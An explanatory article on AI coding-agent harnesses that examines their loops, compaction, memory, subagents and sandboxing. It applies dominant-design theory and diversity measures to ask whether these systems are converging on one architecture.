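# Are AI agent systems converging on a common architecture, and how should forecasts of it be assessed?

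## What an agent system is made of and what the forecasts say

An AI agent system is a language model and the software that lets it act over many steps, such as searching files, running a program, reading the error message and trying again. The model itself only takes in text and produces more text. The software around it, which engineers call the harness and some papers call the scaffold, turns part of that text into actions and feeds the results back to the model. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are agent systems for programming. Others work as personal assistants inside chat services, and some of those also write code.

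Many engineers who build agent systems say the systems are becoming more alike. Their claim is about architecture, meaning the main parts of a system and how they connect, so it can be true of systems that share no code. Most of the evidence comes from programming agents, because many of them have public source code.

### One task, followed through the agent loop

*How the agent loop works*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, follows a small request, "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", from start to finish. The file auth.ts contains code, and a test is a short program that checks whether other code does what it should.

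The harness begins by assembling a prompt, the text the model will receive. The user's one-line request is usually the smallest part of it. The rest is standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools and any earlier conversation. Codex also adds a message about which folders it may write to, another naming the current folder, and any instructions the user has stored in files (Bolin, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, 2026).

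A tool is a function that the harness offers to the model, such as reading a file, editing a file or running a command in the shell, a text interface for operating a computer. The model can only write a request in an agreed format, which the harness then carries out. Willison's *How coding agents work* gives the example of a question about the weather. The system prompt tells the model to end its reply with the function's name and a city between two tags. The harness extracts this request, runs the function and puts the result, 61 degrees and partly cloudy, into the next prompt.

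In the failing-tests example, the model first requests the shell command that runs the project's tests. The harness runs it and returns the output, which shows three failures. Next the model requests the contents of auth.ts and the test file. In the third round it requests an edit to auth.ts and then another run of the tests, and all three now pass. The model then tells the user that the bug is fixed. This reply contains no tool call, so the loop ends.

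This cycle of request, action and result is the agent loop. The model's replies determined the order "run, read, edit, run again" one step at a time. No programmer wrote it in advance, and the harness would have carried out a different order in the same way.

Anthropic counts each reply from the model as a turn, so this session has four turns. Bolin defines a turn as everything between the user's message and the final answer, so the same session in Codex would be one turn. Anyone comparing two systems by their turn counts has to convert the counts to the same definition first.

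The harness can check a request before executing it. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* lists typical checks: whether the tool exists, the arguments are valid, the user must approve, and the file lies inside the project. Permissions are the rules the harness applies in these checks. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a manual mode, where the harness asks the user before every file edit and shell command, and an automatic mode, where a classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones. When the harness refuses a call, the model receives the refusal as the tool's result and typically tries another approach. The user can also cap the number of turns or the cost. A cap of two turns would have stopped the session above before the edit.

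### Why the record grows, and what harnesses do about it

A model keeps nothing between calls, so to continue a session, the harness has to resend the whole record of instructions, tool descriptions, requests and results with each call. The model reads this record as tokens, which are words or fragments of words turned into numbers. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once.

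The total number of tokens sent to the model grows roughly with the square of the number of passes through the loop. If, for example, the opening prompt holds 10,000 tokens and each pass adds 2,000, the fiftieth request carries 108,000 tokens, and the fifty requests together carry 2.95 million. Model providers reduce the repeated computation by caching, which means reusing the work done on any opening stretch of text that has not changed since the last call. Bolin writes that when a setting changes mid-session, the Codex harness tries to keep that stretch intact by appending a new message, where possible, instead of editing earlier ones.

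Caching saves money but does not free space in the context window, so harnesses also use compaction, which shortens the record to fit. Claude Code replaces older messages with a summary and keeps the recent ones, and Anthropic warns that instructions from early in the session may be lost. Codex sends its record to an OpenAI service that returns a shorter list of items. Users can read all of Claude Code's compacted record but not all of Codex's, because one item is encrypted.

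Memory is information that the harness keeps outside the context window and brings back when needed. Claude Code has two kinds. Users write lasting instructions, such as which command runs the tests, in a file named CLAUDE.md. The model writes its own notes in another file, and at the start of each session the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of that file, whichever comes first.

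For a larger job, the model can have the harness start a subagent, a second agent that takes on part of the task. If sixty files used the login code, a subagent could read them all in its own context window and send back one paragraph. Only that paragraph would enter the main agent's record. Raschka points out that subagents need limits, or they duplicate each other's work, change the same files and start more subagents.

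### What multimodal input and reinforcement learning add

Both of these concern the model, not the harness. A multimodal model takes in images, sound or video as well as text. According to Willison, images become tokens that the model processes in the same way as words, although people often assume they pass through separate text-recognition software. The user in the example could attach a screenshot of the broken login page instead of describing it.

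Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding the outcomes of its actions. In programming, the reward can simply be whether the tests pass, which a computer can check automatically. Developers sometimes also train a model further for a particular harness, and Raschka gives OpenAI's separate GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.3-Codex models as an example.

### The seven subsystems of a harness

The amount of software all this requires varies enormously. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven harnesses, including the programming agents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral, and divides each into seven subsystems. The table gives the smallest and largest form of each subsystem. The smallest is always from mini-SWE-agent, a research system from Princeton and Stanford. OpenHands, Hermes and Pi, which appear under "largest", are open-source projects.

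| Subsystem | What it does | Smallest form | Largest form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | Alternates model calls with actions and decides when to stop | One simple loop | OpenHands: a permanent log of every event, with actions in parallel |
| Model integration | Builds the prompt and exchanges messages with the model's provider | One call through a standard library | Hermes: five hand-built connections and 29 provider profiles |
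| Tools and actions | Defines and carries out what the agent can do | The shell, nothing else | Claude Code: 43 tools, some loaded only on demand |
| Memory and context | Rations the context window and keeps knowledge between sessions | A list of messages that only grows | Codex: notes that the agent maintains across sessions |
| Safety and permissions | Decides what runs, what needs approval and what is forbidden | Limits on cost and steps | Codex: written rules, a model that reviews requests, and isolation by the operating system |
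| Orchestration | Starts and coordinates subagents | None | Claude Code: subagents that can start subagents |
| Extensibility | Lets users add abilities | Parts that a programmer can swap | Pi: nearly every feature is an extension |

The core of mini-SWE-agent is about 100 lines of Python, with further code to start it up and connect it to a model. The program puts its instructions and the task into a list of messages. It then repeatedly checks the limits, sends the whole list to the model, appends the reply, runs the shell commands in the reply, and appends their output, until an exit message ends the run. Each command runs in a fresh shell, so a change of folder in one command does not carry over to the next. There is no compaction, so a session cannot continue once it outgrows the context window.

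mini-swe-agent still scores above 74% on SWE-bench Verified with Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025, according to the project's own page, *The minimal AI software engineering agent*. The benchmark is a set of 500 real software problems that human annotators checked for clarity and solvability. The SWE-bench team runs every model inside mini-swe-agent when it wants to compare models rather than harnesses. A single tool can be enough because a model that handles the shell well can do most things through it, as Wang found in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026).

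Codex and mini-SWE-agent have the same loop at the centre, but Codex has about 1.1 million lines of code and mini-SWE-agent has roughly 5,000, about a two-hundredfold difference. Barbaste and colleagues attribute most of the code in the commercial-scale systems to safety, user experience, ways to extend the product, and the various apps through which people use it, rather than to finishing the task.

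Barbaste and colleagues asked what position each harness takes on each of the seven subsystems, and they accepted "none" as an answer. Almost any harness has all seven by that standard, so the table itself doesn't prove that the systems are alike.

### One pattern or many

In *Building Multi-Agent Systems (Part 3)* (January 2026), Shankar, an engineer who had been building agents for over two years, wrote that the "diverse zoo" of designs from 2024 and 2025 was "converging into a single, dominant pattern". In this pattern, one agent plans, another executes, and either can start short-lived subagents for side jobs. Each system runs code on its own disposable computer and has a standard set of tools for the shell, files and search. Builders used to design specialist agents by hand, such as a database expert or a researcher, but now the main agent often starts helpers and writes their instructions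 as needed. Shankar also finds it hard to justify maintaining a custom loop for each product when a general harness such as Claude Code's is often good enough for 90% of uses. The evidence is Shankar's own projects, time spent with current products and conversations with other builders. This kind of evidence is good for noticing a trend early but poor for measuring it, because people who build on the same few products and talk to each other will tend to see the same design everywhere.

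Three months later, *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. Rombaut read the source code of 13 open-source programming agents and found that their designs "resist discrete classification" because they vary by degrees along many dimensions and combine the same few kinds of loop in different ways.

The two accounts conflict less directly than the quotations suggest. Shankar describes a trend over time in what people now build, across many kinds of work. Rombaut describes programming agents at a single moment, several of them research systems built mainly to solve benchmark problems. Rombaut also had to leave out Claude Code, the harness Shankar presents as the general solution, because it had no published source repository. A snapshot of varied designs is compatible with a trend towards one design, but it cannot show that trend.

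Agent systems can also be correctly described as either alike or different, depending on the level of detail. *A Visual Guide to Agent Harnesses* (Grootendorst, 2026) compares four open-source harnesses, Pi, OpenCode, Hermes and OpenClaw, and says that putting the same model in each gives "four completely different agents". It also observes that all four share a core that can read, edit and execute code.

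A dated forecast has to survive this kind of ambiguity. The following one is a specimen, made up for illustration, and it serves as the worked example throughout:

> By the end of 2028, most leading agent systems will share one architecture built from a multimodal model, tool use, memory and reinforcement learning.

The forecast has a date, but four of its words have no fixed meaning. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about the agent systems of 2028 and still disagree about whether it came true.

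"Most" could mean 51% or 90%, and it could refer to systems or to the people who use them. "Leading" could refer to revenue, benchmark scores or stars on GitHub, where programmers publish code and mark projects they like. Ranking by stars would favour open-source projects and miss products that publish no code. "Share" doesn't specify how closely the designs must match. Claude Code and Codex both compact their records, but in different ways, so a judge could count them as one design or two.

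The ambiguity of "architecture" makes the forecast hardest to assess. If the word means a model that calls tools in a loop, mini-SWE-agent and Codex already share one, and that part of the forecast is already true. If it also covers how a system compacts its record or coordinates its subagents, agreement by 2028 looks much less likely.

The forecast's list of ingredients also has problems. Mini-SWE-agent keeps no memory between sessions, so on a strict reading it doesn't fit the forecast, although Barbaste and colleagues count its growing list of messages as a memory subsystem. Reinforcement learning is used to train the model before the system runs, so it isn't part of the running system and nobody can find it by reading the harness's code.

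## Deciding what would count as convergence

Assessors should define convergence before they look at agent systems, because afterwards they can nearly always find a definition that fits. The definition involves five choices: how much detail to compare, which systems to include, how much weight to give each one, how large a share is enough, and how long that share has to last. Researchers who study industries have argued over the same choices since the 1970s, mostly for physical products such as cars and aircraft. They call the outcome a dominant design, meaning one design that holds more than half of a product category for several years.

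### Dominant designs

The innovation researchers William Abernathy and James Utterback developed the idea in 1978 from the history of the car. Early cars ran on gasoline, electricity or steam, were steered with a wheel or a tiller, and had wooden or metal bodies (Henderson and Clark, 1990, *Architectural Innovation*). Eventually the industry settled on a gasoline engine that drove the wheels through a transmission. Engineers then stopped reconsidering the type of engine for each new car and worked on improving gasoline engines.

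Utterback, in *Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries*, divides such histories into three phases. In the fluid phase, products are diverse and often custom-made, and neither makers nor buyers know quite what the product is for. In the transitional phase, at least one design becomes stable enough to manufacture in volume. The specific phase begins when a dominant design standardizes the product, as the sealed cooling unit did for refrigerators. Firms then compete more on price, and most improvements are small.

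In 1990 Anderson and Tushman defined a dominant design as a single configuration, or a narrow range of configurations, that accounts for over 50% of new sales (or new installations, for a production process) and keeps a 50% share for at least four years. They studied cement (from 1888 to 1980), glass and minicomputers, and found that a single standard generally followed a technological breakthrough when patents were not a significant factor.

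They also found that dominant designs lag behind an industry's technical frontier. This makes "leading" ambiguous in the specimen forecast, because the agent systems with the best benchmark scores may not use the most widely used design.

### Level of detail

Murmann and Frenken (2006), in *Toward a systematic framework for research on dominant designs*, reviewed all the empirical studies they could find and saw that researchers had compared products at very different levels of detail. Products that are all the same at the coarsest level are all different at the finest. Abernathy, for example, held that internal combustion won out over steam and electricity in 1902, but that one particular version, the V-8, became dominant only in the 1930s. By these dates, car engines in 1920 had converged on internal combustion but not on an arrangement of cylinders.

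Murmann and Frenken treat a product as a nested hierarchy. An aircraft has wings, the wings have flaps, and the flaps have a frame and a skin. Designers can settle one level while still experimenting at another. To find the levels that matter most, Murmann and Frenken count how many of the product's functions would change if a given part changed. They call the parts that affect many functions "core" and the rest "peripheral", and they say that a dominant design exists when most designs have the same core.

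An interface, the agreed way two parts connect, can also be a core part. Murmann and Frenken consider an industry to have a dominant design if everyone uses the same interfaces, even when the parts they connect vary widely.

The format in which an agent system's model requests tools would probably count as core, because changing it affects every tool, the permission checks and the session record. The wording of a compaction summary would be more peripheral. Systems could therefore share a request format for years while the wording of their summaries grew more varied.

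Henderson and Clark distinguish a product's components from the way they fit together. Ceiling fans and portable fans both have a blade, a motor and a control system, but a ceiling fan manufacturer would have to rethink how those parts work together before it could make a good portable fan. A shared list of components is therefore weak evidence of a shared architecture.

Together these distinctions give four levels at which agent systems could converge.

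| Level | What the systems would share | How they could still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Components | The same kinds of parts, such as a shell tool, a memory file and subagents | In one system the model decides when to start a subagent; in another a programmer has fixed the sequence |
| Interfaces | The same formats for connecting parts, so that a tool written for one system works in the others | One system comes with a single tool and another with forty |
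| Organisation of the parts | The same connections, and the same division of decisions between model and harness | Their tools use incompatible formats, and their code is in different programming languages |
| Code | The same program text, or a large part of it | Two products use the same library to contact the model but build different loops around it |

Each row is a separate claim and needs its own evidence. Grootendorst's observation that four harnesses can all read, edit and execute code is about components. Shankar's pattern of a planning agent, an executing agent and short-lived helpers is about organisation. The specimen forecast lists mostly components, but it predicts a shared architecture, which also requires agreement on organisation.

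Interfaces need their own row because an industry can agree on components without agreeing on how they connect. *When do modular dominant designs emerge?* (Cabigiosu, 2018) distinguishes open standard interfaces, which a whole industry accepts, from closed ones, which belong to a single company. Only a few industries have arrived at dominant designs with open interfaces and separable parts. Makers of cars, watches and bicycle drivetrains still largely design their parts to fit one another. Similarly, every agent system could offer memory and subagents without being able to use another's.

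### Population and weights

The population is the stated set of systems that the claim covers. Murmann and Frenken group products by their operational principle, the basic way the parts combine to do the job. An aeroplane gets lift from its wings and thrust from a propeller or jet, while a helicopter gets both from its rotor, so they would study the two separately even though both carry people through the air.

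An assessor has to define the population of agent systems by something other than the feature under test, for instance by what the systems do for their users. The agent loop is the obvious operational principle for these systems, but if the assessor counts only systems that have a loop, 100% of them will have one whether or not designs are converging.

Measured similarity also depends on what counts as one system. If a company sells three products built on the same harness, counting them as three systems raises the measured similarity even though nobody has made a new design decision.

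Weighting systems by their number of users can change which design leads. For example, if five of ten agent systems use design A, three use B and two use C, then A leads with 50% when each system counts once, just short of a majority. But the two systems with design C might have 60% of all users, while the five with A have 30% and the three with B have 10%. In that case, C leads by users and has a majority.

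Both weightings are valid, since counting each system once measures what developers choose to build, while counting users measures what people work with. Published studies of dominant designs use both kinds of measure, including the number of models on the market and the number of units shipped. Anderson and Tushman's measure, new sales, shows a shift early because a new design can win most of this year's buyers while older products are still widely used. Many agent systems are free, so an assessor would need a substitute for sales, such as new installations.

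### Threshold and duration

Abernathy expected a dominant design to spread through almost the whole industry, a much stricter standard than Anderson and Tushman's 50%. Murmann and Frenken mention thresholds as low as 20%, but prefer to treat dominance as a matter of degree. A forecast has to come out true or false, so it needs a threshold, and half is a natural reading of "most".

The threshold also has to apply to the combination of ingredients, because the forecast is about one shared architecture. Masuda and Haruyama (2024), who studied office and classroom projectors, checked each feature separately and required it to appear in 80% of products. If an assessor did the same with the four ingredients of the specimen forecast and found each in exactly 80% of agent systems, the share of systems with all four could be anything from 20% to 80%. It would be 80% if the same systems lacked all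 four ingredients, and 20% if no system lacked more than one.

Duration matters because agreement can end. Among the cases in Murmann and Frenken's review, aircraft had a dominant design only from 1933 to 1942, and motorcycles only from 1937 to 1949. Variety then increased as both products came to serve a wider range of purposes. Helicopters and microcomputers, in the same study, became less varied. An assessor who stopped measuring aircraft in 1940 would have reported a lasting dominant design, but it ended two years later.

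Anderson and Tushman argue that a dominant design can be recognised only in retrospect. This is partly a result of their definition, since a design that passed 50% last year has not yet had the four years it needs to qualify. But they also argue that several designs may look like winners during the period of experimentation, and that the actual winner becomes obvious only later.

Utterback reports that George White disputed this in 1978, arguing that dominant designs can be recognized early by several of four qualities: they remove a basic technical constraint without imposing strict new ones, make improvements elsewhere in the product more valuable, open new markets, and build on existing operations instead of replacing them. A model that works through the shell arguably has all four, but some of its rivals might too, and White's list includes no numbers for deciding between them.

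Masuda and Haruyama tried to answer the objection with data. They sorted Japanese patent applications for projectors into product inventions and process inventions, and took the point where the two curves crossed as the forecast date of a dominant design. They conclude that the timing can be forecast. However, they deliberately chose a mature industry, where they could assume that a dominant design had already emerged, so their test can't show how often the method would forecast one that never emerges.

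The objection matters less than it seems for judging a dated forecast, because the forecaster gives a probability now and the assessor measures the shares later. But the four-year condition does affect the date. If an architecture must have held 50% for four years by the end of 2028, it must have reached that share by the end of 2024. Shankar described the designs of 2024 and 2025 as a zoo, so on that reading the specimen forecast has almost certainly failed already. If the architecture only has to reach 50% by the end of 2028 and then keep it for four years, the assessor may have to wait until the end of 2032. The forecast's resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding it, would have to specify which reading applies or set a shorter period.

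### Measures

Once those choices are fixed, each design has a share of the population, written p₁, p₂ and so on. The table shows four measures and their values for the ten systems above, which split 5-3-2 across three designs when each system is counted once.

| Measure | Formula | Value for 5-3-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest share | the largest of p₁, p₂, …, pₖ | 0.50 |
| Sum of squared shares | S = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ² | 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38 |
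| Effective number of designs | N = 1 / S | 1 / 0.38 ≈ 2.6 |
| Average overlap | for each pair, features in both ÷ features in either; then the mean over all pairs | 0.66, with the feature lists given below |

Anderson and Tushman's test uses the largest share, which must be more than half. Design A has exactly 50%, so it doesn't pass. If one system moved from C to A, the split would be 6-3-1 and A would pass, so a single project can decide the outcome in a population this small.

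The sum of squared shares also counts the other designs. It is the probability that two systems picked at random have the same design, if the same system can be picked twice. If the two must be different systems, 14 of the 45 possible pairs match, so the probability is 31% instead of 38%. The gap shrinks as the number of systems grows, but with only ten or twenty, assessors have to state which version they used. Tung, Chave and Levin (2026) note in *Beyond species-area curves* that ecologists use the same sum for species, and that economists use it for market concentration and call it the Herfindahl index.

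Its inverse, the effective number, is easier to read. Ten systems that share one design give 1, and ten systems with ten different designs give 10. A 5-3-2 split gives 2.6, so the population is about as varied as one with 2.6 equally common designs.

A plain count of designs would not show how evenly agent systems are spread across them. Tung and colleagues compare two communities of nine individuals, each with two species. The effective number of species is about 1.2 in the community split 8-1 and almost 2 in the one split 5-4. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) explains that the plain count and the effective number belong to one family of measures, which differ in how sensitive they are to rare types. If a hundred agent systems were split 50-30-20 among three designs, adding one system with a new design would raise the plain count from three to four, but the effective number only from 2.63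 to 2.68.

All of this assumes that two designs are either the same or different, but it is not always clear which, as with compaction in Claude Code and Codex. *How to partition diversity* (2014) describes Leinster and Cobbold's measure, which allows for partial similarity. The assessor gives each pair of designs i and j a similarity Zᵢⱼ between 0 and 1. The version of the measure that matches the effective number above is N = 1 / (sum of pᵢ × Zᵢⱼ × pⱼ over all i and j).

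If A and B are half alike and C resembles neither, the ten systems have an effective number of 1.9. Treating A and B as separate designs gives 2.6, and merging them gives 1.5. Using the formula still requires a judgement about what counts as the same, but that judgement is expressed as a number that others can see and change.

Average overlap compares feature lists instead of whole designs. Suppose systems with design A have a shell, a file editor, compaction and subagents, those with B have the first three, and those with C have only the shell. A and B share three of four features, an overlap of 0.75. A and C overlap by 0.25, B and C by 0.33, and two systems with the same design by 1. The mean over all 45 pairs is 0.66. So one could correctly describe these systems as 66% alike on average, or say that only 31% of pairs have the same design.

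Overlap is also the easiest of the four measures to inflate. Adding five features that every agent system has, such as a system prompt and a way to stop, raises the average from 0.66 to 0.86 although no system has changed. The feature list therefore has to be fixed in advance, preferably by someone with no stake in the result.

### Similarity and convergence

Each of these measures describes how similar the systems in a population are on one date. Convergence is an increase in that similarity between dates, so the sum of squared shares, S, must be higher at the later date than at the earlier one.

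A single snapshot can't show that difference. Suppose the ten systems are split 5-3-2 in 2026. If they had ten different designs in 2024, their effective number has fallen from 10 to 2.6, and they have converged. If nine of them had the same design in 2024, the number has risen from 1.2 to 2.6, and they have diverged.

Projectors are a real example. Masuda and Haruyama traced the features of 344 models that three Japanese manufacturers launched between 2000 and 2017. Every model in the period they analysed, from 2003 on, had a D-sub connector, an older analogue video socket. The digital HDMI socket spread quickly, passing 80% of models in 2011 and reaching 100% in 2013. Someone who looked only at 2013 would have found both sockets on every projector and couldn't have told that manufacturers had converged on HDMI but had started out with D-sub.

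Agent systems could be alike for the same reason as the D-sub projectors. If most developers began by copying one early harness, their products were similar from the start and may have been becoming less alike ever since.

Even a real rise in S can have different causes. Existing systems may change their designs, newcomers may adopt the common one, or unusual systems may shut down. If the two systems with design C closed, the share of A would rise from 50% to 62.5% without any developer changing a design. This still counts as convergence under the definition used here, because a larger share of systems has the same architecture, but an assessor should report such exits separately from design changes.

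To measure a trend, the assessor has to apply the same level of detail, admission rule and weights at both dates. This is easier for open-source projects than for most products, because their public repositories keep old versions, so one person can examine the 2024 and 2026 code with the same checklist. The list of projects for 2024 has to come from 2024, though, because a list of those still popular in 2026 would leave out the designs that people abandoned in between.

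## Comparing the source code of current agents

Three studies from 2026 compared the source code of agent systems, and their findings seem to conflict on how alike the systems are. Hu (2026), in *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses*, classified 70 projects by design and found that less than a third of them shared any one way of organising subagents or context. Barbaste and colleagues studied eleven harnesses and found several features that are the same in all of them. Rombaut studied 13 programming agents and found that some parts were very similar across agents while others had almost nothing in common. Most of the conflict disappears when one compares the systems at the same level of detail.

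All three studies are snapshots, so they measure similarity, not convergence.

### How the studies chose and coded their systems

Rombaut started with 22 candidates from benchmark leaderboards, GitHub and earlier surveys, and kept 13 programming agents with readable source code. The selection left out near-duplicates, which makes the sample look more varied than the field it came from. Rombaut worked alone, using language models to help navigate the code, and later rechecked 296 claims against it. The recheck confirmed 267 claims, corrected 19 (mostly for wrong line numbers) and found 10 to be slight simplifications. Because Rombaut did both the original analysis and the recheck, a consistent misreading could have survived both.

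Hu's 70 projects range from community programs of about 500 lines to Codex and Claude Code. Sixteen are variants or relatives of one project, OpenClaw. AI agents gathered the evidence under a written procedure, and people made the final classifications. A second review of 15 projects matched 94% of the entries, a figure not corrected for chance agreement. The classifications for each project are in an internal archive, so outsiders can't recount them.

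Some of Hu's numbers are also impossible. The paper reports that 89% of projects combine strong isolation with structured safety rules, and its example of strong isolation is a container, a sealed-off environment for running programs. But only 31% of the projects use containers, and another 7% use a different kind of sandbox. This makes the analysis of which features occur together too unreliable to use. The tables of subagent, context and tool designs are more reliable, since their counts add up to 70.

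Barbaste and colleagues picked eleven harnesses to cover a range of design philosophies, maturity levels and market positions, and read about four million lines of code. Ten of the versions date from mid-2026, but for Claude Code they had to use a leaked source snapshot from March. They list 15 significant harnesses that they did not study, seven of which, including GitHub's Copilot CLI and Cursor's harness, publish no source code.

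The three studies' samples overlap. Nine of the eleven harnesses are among Hu's 70 projects, and Codex, OpenHands, OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI appear in all three.

### Loops and tools

Seven of Rombaut's 13 systems mainly use the plain agent loop. Of the other six, Agentless is a fixed pipeline of ten stages, and the model never decides what happens next. In Aider, the user picks the files and the model only writes the edits. AutoCodeRover and Prometheus move through set phases, such as searching and then writing a fix. DARS-Agent and Moatless Tools explore a tree of alternative actions and can go back to an earlier point when a branch looks bad.

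Eleven of the 13 agents combine more than one control pattern. Aider, for instance, runs code checks and tests after the model's edits and sends any errors back to the model for another try, up to three times by default. The two exceptions are Agentless and mini-SWE-agent, both deliberately simple.

Seven of the 13 systems (54%) use a plain loop, just over the 50% threshold for a dominant design. If systems are weighted by the GitHub stars that Rombaut lists, those seven have 90% of the weight, and the effective number of loop designs falls from 3.0 to 1.2. Stars are a poor substitute for user counts, but small errors in them could not explain a gap this large. Apart from Aider, all the systems with another kind of loop are research projects with a few thousand stars or fewer.

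By Barbaste and colleagues' count, all eleven harnesses they examined have some version of the plain loop. That count includes Aider, although they also note that Aider has no loop of tool calls. A stricter count would exclude it, leaving ten.

The agents differ widely in how many tools they have, but less in what those tools do. The number in Rombaut's sample ranges from 0 in Aider to 37 in Moatless Tools. Yet all nine systems in which the model directs the work can read, search, edit and execute code. Mini-SWE-agent does all four through the shell, while Moatless Tools has six tools for searching alone.

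Editing is a less clear case. Rombaut describes a trend towards exact string replacement, where the model supplies a piece of existing text and its replacement, but only five of the 13 systems (38%) offer it. Barbaste and colleagues count eight editing strategies in their 11 systems.

### No agent frameworks and no embedding search

The most striking agreement among the eleven harnesses is that they all lack two things. The first is a general-purpose agent framework such as LangChain, LangGraph or AutoGen, which provides ready-made parts for building agents, including the loop, memory and coordination between agents. Barbaste and colleagues checked for these three and about a dozen others and found none in any harness's running code. Google has two agent frameworks of its own, and Gemini CLI uses neither.

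The developers wrote their own loops instead, but they use libraries for narrower jobs. OpenHands, Aider and mini-SWE-agent all contact models through LiteLLM, which provides one interface to many companies' models, and OpenCode uses a library from the company Vercel to stream replies and dispatch tool calls. So the finding depends partly on how one distinguishes a framework from an ordinary library.

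The source code doesn't show why developers wrote their own loops instead of using a framework, but one likely reason is that the loop is easy to write. The core of Pi's loop is about 790 lines, so a framework would save little work. The harder parts depend on the product and the model. Claude Code runs several file reads at once but makes edits one at a time. OpenCode keeps its list of pending jobs in the session record so that it can resume after a crash. A framework's ready-made loop may make that kind of control harder. Barbaste and colleagues also point out that Anthropic warned against general-purpose frameworks in its published advice on building agents.

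Frameworks have advantages too. Prometheus, in Rombaut's sample, is built on the LangGraph framework, which represents the work as a graph of steps and permitted transitions. LangGraph can then display the graph, save its state and resume from a saved point. Hu's 70 projects also include a system built on LangGraph, Deep Agents, which comes from LangChain's own developers. The absence of frameworks from these eleven harnesses therefore doesn't extend to agent systems in general.

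The second missing feature is embedding-based search over code. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a passage, so passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. To search code this way, a program cuts the files into pieces, computes an embedding for each piece, and returns the pieces whose embeddings are closest to the question's. A search for "where do users sign in" could find a function called `authenticate` even though they share no words.

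None of the eleven harnesses searches code like this. Most let the model run ordinary text searches with a tool such as ripgrep, or look up files by name. To find the sign-in code, a model might search for "login", get nothing useful, try "auth" and then open the file it finds. Some harnesses also use tree-sitter, a program that breaks code down into its functions and other parts. Many load instruction files that users leave in the project.

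Plain text search works because the model can read the results and rephrase the query. It also avoids having to update an index of embeddings each time the agent edits a file. Rombaut found that systems in which the model directs the work mostly leave the searching to it, while systems with a fixed sequence of steps tend to index the code beforehand. The drawback of plain text search is that it takes extra rounds through the loop when the model's first guess at a word is wrong.

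Aider builds its index without embeddings. It maps which files refer to which others and ranks the files with PageRank, the method Google developed for web pages, giving extra weight to files and names that have come up in the conversation.

Embedding search exists elsewhere. Moatless Tools offers it to the model as a tool, and seven of Hu's 70 projects manage context mainly through a vector database (the usual way to store embeddings) or similar retrieval. Among the eleven, Hermes and OpenClaw offer embeddings as an option for remembering conversations.

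Both absences are real patterns, but they are weak evidence of a common architecture, because systems that lack the same component can still differ in the components they have. For example, harnesses without a framework can have very different loops.

### Context and memory

Nine of the eleven harnesses can compact the record by having a model summarise its older part, but their methods differ. Barbaste and colleagues put seven of these in one family, which compacts at a set threshold: Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, Mistral Vibe, Hermes, Pi and OpenCode. They treat Aider and OpenHands as separate strategies because Aider summarises in repeated halves and OpenHands lets developers swap in different methods. Mini-SWE-agent does not compact the record. No two of the seven work in quite the same way, as these five show.

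| Harness | When compaction starts | What happens to the record |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Within 13,000 tokens of the limit | A summary replaces the older messages, and up to five files are loaded again |
| Gemini CLI | At 50% of the limit | The newest 30% stays word for word |
| Hermes | At roughly half the window | The session closes and a linked one begins, so the full record survives |
| Pi | 16,384 tokens below the limit | The latest 20,000 tokens stay, and the old summary is merged into the new one |
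| OpenCode | When only the space reserved for the reply is left | The last two user turns stay, and the summary follows fixed headings |

With a window of 200,000 tokens, Gemini CLI would compact at 100,000 and Claude Code at about 187,000. A user who gave an important instruction early on would risk losing it much sooner in Gemini CLI. So the share of harnesses with the same design is nine, seven or one of eleven, depending on how detailed the comparison is.

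Rombaut's sample is more varied because it includes systems that keep the record from growing. Prometheus has a separate list of messages for each step and clears some of them before a retry. AutoCodeRover stops searching after 15 rounds. Agentless has no conversation to shorten because each call to the model is independent. In Cline, the model itself can trigger a summary when the record becomes unwieldy. Rombaut counts seven compaction strategies among the 13 systems.

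Memory between sessions varies even more. Barbaste and colleagues regard it as the area where the big companies' harnesses now differ most, and they sort the designs by who writes the memories and who checks them. In Codex, a background process extracts facts from past sessions, and a subagent without network access then merges them into the stored notes. In Gemini CLI, a subagent also reviews past sessions, but it puts proposed additions in an inbox for the user to approve. Hermes keeps two small files, capped at 2,200 and 1,375 characters, and loads them once at the start of a session. OpenClaw can run a memory subagent before each reply. Pi and mini-SWE-agent deliberately keep only the record of the session.

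A false "fact" stored by Codex's subagent could affect later sessions without the user ever having seen it. Gemini CLI gives the user a chance to reject it, but this adds one more thing to review.

In Rombaut's sample, five systems keep no memory between sessions, and four of those exist mainly to solve benchmark problems. Benchmarks treat each problem as independent, so there is nothing useful to remember. Whether most agent systems have memory therefore depends on how many research systems the population includes.

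### Safety and sandboxing

The designs differ most in safety. A sandbox is a barrier, usually enforced by the operating system, that limits which files a program can change and whether it can reach the network. Six of the eleven harnesses offer some form of isolation: Codex, Gemini CLI, Claude Code, OpenHands, Hermes and mini-SWE-agent. The other five, Mistral Vibe, Pi, OpenCode, Aider and OpenClaw, have none built in.

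Suppose the model requests a shell command that deletes a folder outside the project. Codex's Linux sandbox makes the file system read-only except for certain folders, so the deletion would fail. OpenCode has no such barrier, but it parses the command, works out which folders would be affected, and asks the user about any outside the project. Pi simply runs the command with the user's permissions.

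When Hermes runs on the user's own machine, it always refuses twelve kinds of command, such as erasing the whole disk, even if the user has turned approvals off. It also undoes tricks that could disguise dangerous commands, then checks requests against 47 patterns of such commands. For real isolation, the user has to make Hermes run its commands elsewhere, such as in a container or on a remote machine.

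Pi's developers deliberately left out a sandbox, arguing in the documentation that a partial one "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". This worry is reasonable, since a user who trusts a partial sandbox may take more risks than one who knows there is none. But without a built-in sandbox, users have to set up their own protection, and some won't.

Several harnesses also have a model judge how risky an action is. In the version of Codex that Rombaut read, a separate model scores each tool call for risk from 0 to 100, and the harness blocks anything above 80. OpenHands can combine several checks, including the agent's own rating of its action, and uses the most severe result.

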